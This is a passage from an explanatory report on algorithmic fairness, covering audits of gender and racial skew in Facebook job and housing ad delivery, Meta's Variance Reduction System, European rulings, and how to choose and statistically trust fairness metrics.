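4. The advertisement with the highest total value appears.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

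total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely a person is to take the action the employer wants. Suppose the bid is $5 per click, the quality score is 0.02, and Facebook predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. The total value is 0.12 for a man and 0.07 for a woman. If the best rival advertisement has a total value of 0.10 for everyone, every man sees the job and no woman does, even though Facebook predicts that women are half as likely as men to click. In practice, rivals differ from person to person, so women would see the job less often rather than never.

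### What causes the skew

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook advertisements, none targeted by sex, to test whether delivery alone could skew the audience.

An advertisement's budget alone affected the share of men and women who saw it. When the researchers ran identical advertisements with daily budgets from $1 to $50, the audience fell from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% men at high ones. This is probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women, so an advertiser with a small budget mostly wins auctions to reach men. The researchers therefore gave all the advertisements in each later experiment the same budget.

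The picture had a much larger effect. An advertisement linking to a bodybuilding site, with no text and a blank picture, reached an audience that was 48% men, and a similar one linking to a cosmetics site reached 40% men. Adding text and a headline changed little. With pictures, the bodybuilding advertisement reached over 75% men and the cosmetics one over 90% women.

The skew was there from the start, before viewers had much chance to respond. This suggests it did not arise because women ignored the bodybuilding picture and Facebook then stopped showing it to them. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after about six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked.

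In their best test, the researchers made five stereotypically masculine and five stereotypically feminine pictures about 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square while the file still contained the image. When the advertisements targeted all US adults, men made up 58% of the audience for the masculine pictures and 44% for the feminine ones, much like the results for the visible versions. Viewers could not have reacted to the difference, so Facebook's software must have classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested. User behaviour may still matter indirectly, because the software presumably learned to make these predictions from responses to earlier advertisements.

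Ali and colleagues then advertised eleven kinds of job to one audience, at the same time and with the same bidding strategy. The most skewed results were:

| Job | People who saw the advertisements |
|---|---|
| Lumber worker | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Janitor | Over 65% women, over 75% Black |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |

Facebook reports the sex of viewers but not their race. To infer race, the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build an audience of white people from some areas and Black people from others, then checked where the viewers were. About 10% of deliveries went outside those areas. All the job advertisements faced the same competition from other advertisers, so the differences in who saw them must come from their content. The study doesn't establish how skewed the delivery of job advertisements on Facebook is in general.

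Underrepresentation is an unlikely cause of the skew, since Facebook has plenty of data on women. A feedback loop within the campaign cannot explain it either, because the skew exists from the first hours. A slower loop across many campaigns is possible but untested. Corpus bias is the closest fit, if the software learned to associate certain pictures and jobs with certain people.

### The objection about qualifications

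Facebook could reply that more men saw the ad for the lumber job because more men are qualified for it. This objection also matters in court, because US employment law lets employers state a preference for qualifications that a job really requires.

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) advertised pairs of jobs that had similar requirements but different existing workforces.

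| Job | Workforce with more men | Workforce with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% men) | Instacart (over 50% women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% women among all staff) | Netflix (35% women in technical jobs) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% women in car dealerships generally) | Reeds Jewelers (62% women in jewellery shops generally) |

Someone who can deliver pizza can also deliver groceries. If Facebook considered only qualifications, advertisements for the two jobs should reach the same mix of women and men.

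**Delivery skew** is the difference between a group's share of the people who saw an advertisement and its share of the reachable audience, meaning the people the employer targeted who were qualified and online while the advertisement ran. Outsiders can't observe the reachable audience, so they may instead measure raw skew, which uses everyone in the audience the employer requested, whether or not they were qualified and online.

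Suppose an auditor targets equal numbers of women and men on two platforms, but only 40% of the people online at the time are women.

| | Pizza job | Grocery job | Gap between jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Platform A** | | | |
| Women among viewers | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Raw skew (from 50%) | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Delivery skew (from 40%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Platform B** | | | |
| Women among viewers | 32% | 48% | 16 |
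| Raw skew (from 50%) | −18 | −2 | 16 |
| Delivery skew (from 40%) | −8 | +8 | 16 |

Raw skew makes platform A look biased against women when it is only showing the jobs to whoever is online. Raw skew also makes platform B's grocery advertisement look almost fair. The gap between the paired jobs doesn't depend on the baseline, so the auditor doesn't need to know who was online.

In February 2021 the researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with a different audience each time. On Facebook, all nine tests showed a significant gender gap in the same direction as the gap in the existing workforce. For instance, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advertisement than for the Instacart one. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine tests showed a significant gap, and that result was barely significant. Chance alone would produce at least one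 such result in nine tests more than a third of the time.

The LinkedIn tests could have missed a small skew. In one set, women made up 49% of viewers of the Domino's advertisement and 54% of viewers of the Instacart one, counting only viewers whose sex the researchers could infer. At that sample size, a gap had to exceed roughly 7 percentage points to be statistically significant. But in the same set, the audiences for the sales job advertisements differed by 6 points in the opposite direction to the gender difference in the workforce, so there is no sign of a consistent pattern.

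A paired test also cannot detect a skew that affects both jobs equally. If a platform showed every driving job mostly to men, the Domino's and Instacart advertisements would have the same skew and the gap would be zero. The LinkedIn result therefore does not rule out that LinkedIn steers women away from whole occupations. The pairs control for qualifications but not for interest, since women may be more interested in working for one employer than the other. Imana and colleagues argue that predicted interest is a business reason for the skew but may not legally justify it.

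The employer's choice of objective explains part of the skew. These tests asked Facebook to find people likely to take an action, such as applying. When the researchers instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank, but seven of the nine tests on Facebook still showed a significant skew, which the employer's choice of objective can hardly explain.

### The Variance Reduction System

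In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing advertisements and settled within a week. According to *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the Justice Department's page on the case, the complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in delivery. Meta later chose to extend the system to job and credit advertisements.

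The Variance Reduction System compares two shares for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the advertisements that people in the target audience saw on Meta in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is its share of the showings, or impressions, of this particular advertisement. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

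If women have an eligible ratio of 55% but a delivery ratio of 40%, the variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15), or 15%, which is the share of impressions that would have to move from men to women. The system tries to close the gap by raising or lowering Meta's bids for different people while the advertisement runs. It uses the sex that people report and estimates their race from surname and postcode.

The settlement sets targets for how many housing advertisements must have a low variance. These are the targets for advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions:

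| | Variance of 10% or less | Variance of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 91.7% of advertisements | 84.5% |
| Estimated race | 81.0% | 61.0% |

The consulting firm Guidehouse issued five reports on compliance between June 2023 and October 2024. Meta pays the reviewer and proposes who it will be, subject to the department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies. It places no advertisements of its own and cannot see Meta's internal data, so it can catch errors in the calculation much more easily than errors in the data.

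In an independent check published in 2025, Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical advertisements for products such as golf, insurance and university courses. They switched the system on for one advertisement in each pair by declaring it a housing advertisement. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system. The system brought it below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 comparisons without the system.

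These figures probably overstate how well the system works. The researchers could not see the eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements that used the system. Those advertisements would be close to their own average even if the system had the wrong target ratio. The test is good evidence that the system makes the audiences of different advertisements more alike, but weaker evidence that those audiences match the eligible audience.

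The system did much less for job advertisements than for housing advertisements. The researchers ran one hair-product advertisement under different declarations, to three audiences each time. Black users made up 43–44% of viewers when it was declared as housing, 55–60% when it was declared as employment or credit, and 60–65% with the system off. The variance for the employment version stayed above the 10% limit that the settlement sets for housing. The researchers tested only one advertisement, but the result suggests that Meta applies a looser standard where no court requires otherwise.

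The settlement's own measure has three gaps:

- It counts impressions, not people. If an advertisement appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex has half the impressions. With an eligible ratio of 50% the variance is zero.
- It counts every advertisement equally, whatever its size. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements, the largest 19% received 78.9% of the impressions. Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though the researchers did not find that it does so.
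- It permits levelling down. Switching the system on reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by 9.82% on average, and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement.

Ads can be delivered more fairly without reaching fewer people. When the researchers split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, they generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Most employers don't know the race of their audience, but Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates of race it already makes.

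### Decisions on job advertisements in Europe

The European cases began with tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which placed real job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex. In its British test, 96% of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics were men, and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. The audience for pilot jobs was 75% men, and the audience for psychologist jobs was 77% women. These raw skews do not separate qualifications from other causes, but a shortage of women online could not explain why women made up most of two of the four audiences.

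On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta was engaging in indirect sex discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one sex without good reason. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports the institute's finding that Facebook's job-ad algorithm reinforced stereotypes. The institute said Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm to prevent this.

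On 10 October 2025, France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, similarly found that Facebook's system treats users differently because of their gender and that this is indirect discrimination, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). It recommended that Meta take measures to make job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to do so. Meta publicly rejected the ruling in early November.

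The deadline passed in early 2026, apparently without a resolution. Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an article from October 2026, describes both rulings but reports no change to the system and no penalty. According to the article, Meta argued throughout the Dutch case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for one of the groups that complained, told the agency that Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location. Court oversight of the US housing settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department.

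### Why the usual checks miss the harm

An advertising platform normally judges its predictions by whether people click as often as predicted. Suppose an employer can afford 10,000 impressions, and the audience contains 10,000 men and 10,000 women. Facebook predicts that 3% of the men and 2% of the women will click, and both predictions are exactly right.

| | Only men see the job | Equal numbers see it |
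|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 300 | 250 |
| Women who see the job | 0 | 5,000 |
| Error in predicted click rates | 0 | 0 |

The predictions are perfectly calibrated for both sexes, yet under the delivery that brings the most clicks, 200 women who would have clicked never see the job, and better predictions would not help them. If Facebook instead underestimated women's interest, it would have few clicks from women to help it discover the mistake, because it can only check predictions for people who saw the advertisement.

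Equal targeting options do not show that a job advertisement is delivered fairly. After lawsuits in the United States, Facebook stopped employers there from targeting job advertisements by age, sex or postcode, and later did the same in Canada and the EU. This prevents an employer from deliberately excluding women, but the auction still determines who in the audience sees the advertisement. Every job advertisement in the 2019 and 2021 studies would pass a check of its targeting. An employer's impact ratio can also miss the harm, because it covers only people who applied.

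Meta could measure delivery skew directly because it knows who was online and who saw each advertisement. It would need to count people instead of impressions, and to publish the number of people reached in each group as well as each group's share of the audience, so that readers would not mistake a smaller audience in every group for an improvement. Outside auditors do not have Meta's data, and paired advertisements are their best substitute.

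## How to choose a metric and trust its result

Choosing a fairness metric starts with the decision the system makes, because the same model can look fair or unfair depending on which errors an evaluator counts. The evaluator then has to check that there is enough data to trust the result.

### A procedure

Suppose a bank uses a model to freeze payments that look fraudulent, and wants to know whether the model treats customers of different ethnic groups fairly. It could proceed as follows:

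1. Name the decision and the people each error hurts. A wrongly frozen payment hurts an honest customer, who may miss the rent. A missed fraud hurts the customer whose card was stolen, or the bank that refunds them.
2. Ask whether the recorded truth is reliable. If the bank's investigators are quicker to suspect some groups, error rates based on their decisions will hide this, and the bank needs a metric that does not use those decisions.
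3. Identify the output that matters. The model produces a score, but the customer experiences a yes-or-no decision at one threshold.
4. Choose a primary metric for the most serious harm, and a second one for what the first cannot detect. Here the primary metric could be the false positive rate. The false negative rate guards against a bank that reduces one group's false alarms by checking its payments less carefully.
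5. Choose the groups, the unit of analysis and the time span before looking at any results.

Choosing a metric starts with a judgement about values. Howard (2022) describes weighing each kind of error by the harm it does to society, and *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls the choice of metric a policy choice.

The unit of analysis is easy to overlook, but a model with the same error rate per payment for two groups can affect their customers very differently. Suppose the bank wrongly freezes 1% of honest payments in each group, but customers in one group make 50 payments a month and customers in the other make 5. If the errors are independent, a customer's chance of having at least one payment wrongly frozen in a month is 39% in the first group and 5% in the second.

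The time span matters because frozen payments affect the next model's training data. A single audit at launch cannot detect a gap that grows with retraining.

| Output | Primary metric | Second metric | What the second metric can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, with reliable ground truth | The more harmful error rate | The other error rate | Fewer errors of one kind at the cost of more of the other |
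| Decision, without reliable ground truth | Impact ratio | Counterfactual test | Unequal treatment of identical cases |
| Score that people read as a probability | Calibration | False negative rate at the threshold in use | A calibrated score that misses most cases |
| Ranking | Exposure | Quality of the recommendations | Exposure for items that nobody wants |
| Text written for a user | Counterfactual test | Accuracy of the answers | Equally poor answers for everyone |
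| Pictures or stories of people | Representation shares | Errors on prompts that imply a group | Diversity where it is historically wrong |

### Published guides

The Aequitas fairness tree, part of an audit toolkit from the University of Chicago, is built on similar questions. It first separates concern about who is selected from concern about errors. For errors, it points to metrics based on false positives when decisions are punitive, and to metrics based on missed cases when they are assistive. That works well for bail or a housing programme. The bank's freeze is harder to classify because it punishes an honest customer but protects a victim of fraud.

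Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) offer a more recent guide in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They screened 820 records, included 42 studies and found 63 fairness metrics. Readers using their decision diagram decide whether the patterns in the existing data are an acceptable reference, whether to assess probabilities or decisions, and which kind of performance to compare.

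Both guides assume that the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome. They don't cover outputs such as a song's position in a list or a chatbot's story, which have no "positive" to count. They also omit metrics that require counterfactual predictions.

Matos and colleagues recommend comparing AUROC across groups. Relying on AUROC alone is risky, because false positive rates can differ between groups even when no AUROC gap is detectable, as with most of the chest X-ray models tested in Boston. They also advise against equalized odds, because it merges two error rates into one criterion that is hard to interpret. This advice is sensible if evaluators report both rates separately.

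Only one of the 63 metrics, subgroup net benefit, measures whether a model's decisions do more good than harm. For each group it is

sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

where w is the odds at the threshold. If doctors act on any risk above 20%, w is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, meaning that they accept four false alarms to find one ill patient. In the earlier chest X-ray example, the model was 90% accurate for both groups but missed 10% of ill patients in group A and 30% in group B. Its net benefit is 0.16 for A and 0.13 for B, a loss equivalent to 30 ill patients per 1,000 people.

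Net benefit also falls when a disease is rarer in a group, so a gap between groups does not prove unfairness. Matos and colleagues think the metric is promising but needs more testing.

### Unequal performance and dependence on the group

"Bias" can mean that a model works less well for one group, or that its predictions depend on group membership. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 415 papers and found that researchers often confuse the two. For example, some papers cite uneven accuracy in face recognition as their motivation, then try to stop a model from using sex as a shortcut.

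Li and colleagues built two artificial datasets to show that either problem can occur without the other.

| | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 | Positive predictions, group 1 | Positive predictions, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven performance only | 100% | 65.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Dependence only | 86.0% | 86.0% | 35.9% | 64.6% |

In the first dataset, group 2 made up 1% of the training examples and needed a different dividing line between positive and negative. The model learned the majority's line and applied it to everyone. In the second dataset, group membership almost determined the right answer during training but not during testing. The model still relied on it during testing and made equally many mistakes in both groups.

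Comparing accuracy would miss the second problem, and demographic parity would miss the first. The same happened with real celebrity photographs. When hair colour matched sex perfectly in the training data, the accuracy gap between women and men was close to zero, even though the model depended most on sex in that case.

However, a weakness of the review's definition of dependence is that it counts any difference in prediction rates between groups, so any model that violates demographic parity is dependent. A lender that ignores sex but approves more men because they have higher incomes would count as dependent. An evaluator needs a counterfactual test to find out whether a model actually uses a group signal.

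The two problems also need different remedies. More training examples from a group may help with uneven performance. But when Li and colleagues used census data with equal numbers of women and men to train a model to predict who had a high income, the model was still right for 85% of women and 78% of men.

### How many people are enough?

Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of a group. For an error rate p measured on n people, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

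p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The interval runs from about 4% to 16% with 100 people, and from 9.4% to 10.6% with 10,000. A sample 100 times larger makes the interval only 10 times narrower.

If one group has an error rate of 10% and another has 15%, the gap is 5 points. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 14 points, so the evaluator cannot tell which group the model serves worse. With 10,000 in each, it runs from about 4 to 6 points.

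The n in the formula is the number of people who could have suffered that error. If 20 of 100 patients are ill, n for the false negative rate is 20. If the model misses two of those 20, the rate is 10%, but a method suited to small samples gives an interval from about 3% to 30%.

Finding no errors is weak evidence too. If a system makes no errors in 100 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). After 10,000 trials without an error, that upper limit falls to 0.03%, which is still ten times the false match rate at which NIST compares face recognition systems.

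All this assumes independent observations. In face verification, each photograph appears in many comparisons, so a million comparisons provide less evidence than a million independent ones would. Researchers often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and measures how much the result varies. *Assessing Performance and Fairness Metrics in Face Recognition* explains that the simple bootstrap is invalid for these error rates and needs a correction called recentring.

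Matos and colleagues found that researchers rarely report confidence intervals for fairness metrics. This omission is serious because the groups of most concern are often the smallest.

### Many groups

With 40 groups, there are 780 pairs to compare. At the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator should expect about 39 "significant" gaps from a perfectly fair model. The evaluator can name a few main comparisons in advance or correct for the number of tests, as Bommasani and colleagues did with 772 job positions.

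Even if an auditor reports only the gap between the best and worst groups, adding groups will usually widen that gap without any change in the model. Suppose the true error rate is 10% in every group and each group has 100 people. By chance alone, the expected gap is about 3 percentage points between two groups, but about 13 between the best and worst of 40.

But leaving out combinations of race, sex and age can hide real harm, such as the false alarms for Black women in the British police test. A reasonable compromise is to look at many combinations, treat large gaps as leads, and confirm them with new data.

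Evaluators also have to combine the results for all the groups into a verdict, a step that *Beyond base metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) describes as often overlooked. If four groups have error rates of 2%, 2%, 2% and 10%, the gap between best and worst is 8 points. The gap is the same if the rates are 2%, 10%, 10% and 10%, although three groups are now badly served instead of one. The average distance from the best group, taken across all four groups, is 2 points in the first case and 6 in the second.

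### When nobody recorded the group

Many datasets contain no race or sex, so evaluators infer them from names, addresses or faces. Suppose a model errs on 20% of group A and 10% of group B, and the inference software mislabels 10% of each group as the other. If the groups are equally large, the measured error rates are 19% and 11%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. If group A is a tenth of the population, half of the people labelled A belong to B, and the measured gap is about 5 points.

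In this example the mistakes hide unfairness, but they can also exaggerate it. A blurred face may be hard both to recognise and to assign to a group, so recognition errors would concentrate in whichever group the software picks when unsure. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that more reliable inference makes fairness estimates less biased and less variable. Evaluators can check the inferred labels against a sample of people who reported their own group.

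### Ratios or differences

The ratio between two groups' rates can change greatly depending on whether it is calculated from successes or failures. If an employer accepts 90% of men and 80% of women, the ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's is 0.89, which looks mild. But the employer rejects 20% of women and 10% of men, so women are twice as likely to be rejected. The difference between the groups is 10 percentage points for both acceptances and rejections.

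As in face verification, differences between group rates are better for estimating how many people a gap affects, and ratios are better for exposing gaps in rare errors. Reporting each group's rate lets readers calculate both.

Some metrics divide a group's error rate by the overall rate, as *SynthFaces* (2026) does for false non-matches. The result then depends on each group's share of the test set. *SynthFaces* notes that AgeDB-30, a standard face test set, is 88% white. If a system failed on 2% of white people and 6% of others, the ratio for the others would be 2.4 on AgeDB-30 and 1.5 on a test set with equal numbers of both. *SynthFaces* also uses a balanced test set, which avoids this distortion.

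### Do the metrics disagree in practice?

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) tested two face recognition models and concluded that fairness metrics contradict each other. It introduces a disagreement index, where 0 means the metrics agree perfectly and values above 1 indicate substantial disagreement. The index was 1.10 to 1.14 for FaceNet and 0.99 to 1.05 for ArcFace.

This is poor evidence. Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, not by a demographic trait. In the paper's printed group results, accuracy, false positives and false negatives rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst. Applying the paper's formula to those results gives an index of 0.02 if high accuracy counts as good and high error rates as bad, but 0.91 if high accuracy is treated like a high error rate. The paper does not mention correcting for this, so the disagreement it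 reports may be largely an artefact, although it was calculated at different thresholds from the printed results.

The paper's numbers also cannot all be right. A group with a 5% false positive rate and a 3% false negative rate must have an accuracy between 95% and 97%, but the paper reports 90%.

Fime, a company that tests biometric systems, compared 19 fairness metrics under varied conditions. Its paper *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* reports that the metrics can lead to different conclusions, and that the right one depends on the type of bias. This is plausible, and it agrees with the proofs that some fairness criteria conflict. It is also a reason to choose the metric before seeing the results, because a developer with 19 options can probably find one that makes the system look fair.

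According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the international standard for biometric tests, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, calls for differences and ratios in both false matches and false non-matches for each group, rather than a single score. The standard also recommends one threshold for everyone, but *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) still reports an older measure with separate thresholds so that its results can be compared with earlier papers.

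### What engineers and researchers do

In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who build recommenders at seven companies, each with over a billion customers a year. All 11 said they spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. They usually started with metrics from earlier projects, which one engineer called "intuition-based", and wrote more than five new ones in a typical project.

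Most academic metrics did not fit their work. One engineer had thousands of groups to consider, and another said that most of the training data was too sparse to enforce fairness between groups. Half had trouble reusing their own companies' older metrics, because nobody had documented them properly. The companies' fairness teams usually joined only once a model was in online testing, when changes were harder to make.

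The interviews took place in 2022, and people who agree to discuss fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The interviews are good evidence that these problems exist, but not of how common the problems are now. They also suggest that engineers will follow a procedure only if it is short and starts early. Writing down why the team chose a metric would take little effort and help the next team.

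Papers on medical models often don't measure fairness at all. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 45 prominent papers on models for heart disease and COVID-19, and none evaluated a fairness metric. Even researchers who study fairness tend to neglect calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual outcomes. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) found it in nine of about 270 studies. An exception is *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026), which focuses on calibration in each subgroup.

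### What the law requires

Few laws name a fairness metric, but New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which the city has enforced since July 2023, does. It requires employers to publish the results of a yearly independent audit that reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a very low ratio can still comply with it.

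The four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines is closer to a pass mark, but Matos and colleagues note that meeting it is neither necessary nor sufficient under US disparate impact law. Meta's settlement over housing advertisements set numerical targets, but only for Meta.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Developers must also state in their technical documentation how they measured potentially discriminatory effects, but the Act doesn't specify a fairness metric or an acceptable gap. It allows them to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, which could ease the problem of missing group labels.

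The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

EU discrimination law offers some guidance on choosing a metric. Matos and colleagues cite legal research that links it to **conditional statistical parity**, which requires equal selection rates across groups among people who are alike on legitimate factors. For example, an employer might compare promotion rates for women and men in the same job grade. Deciding which factors are legitimate is difficult, because the grade may itself result from earlier discrimination.

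The law gives even less guidance for recommenders. Yan and colleagues point out that US law prohibits racial discrimination in recommending jobs but not in recommending romantic partners. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks such as discrimination every year, but it doesn't specify a fairness metric. The engineers in the interviews praised their legal teams for giving clear answers, and one wished that the fairness guidelines were as clear, but the law rarely gives a clear answer on which metric to choose.
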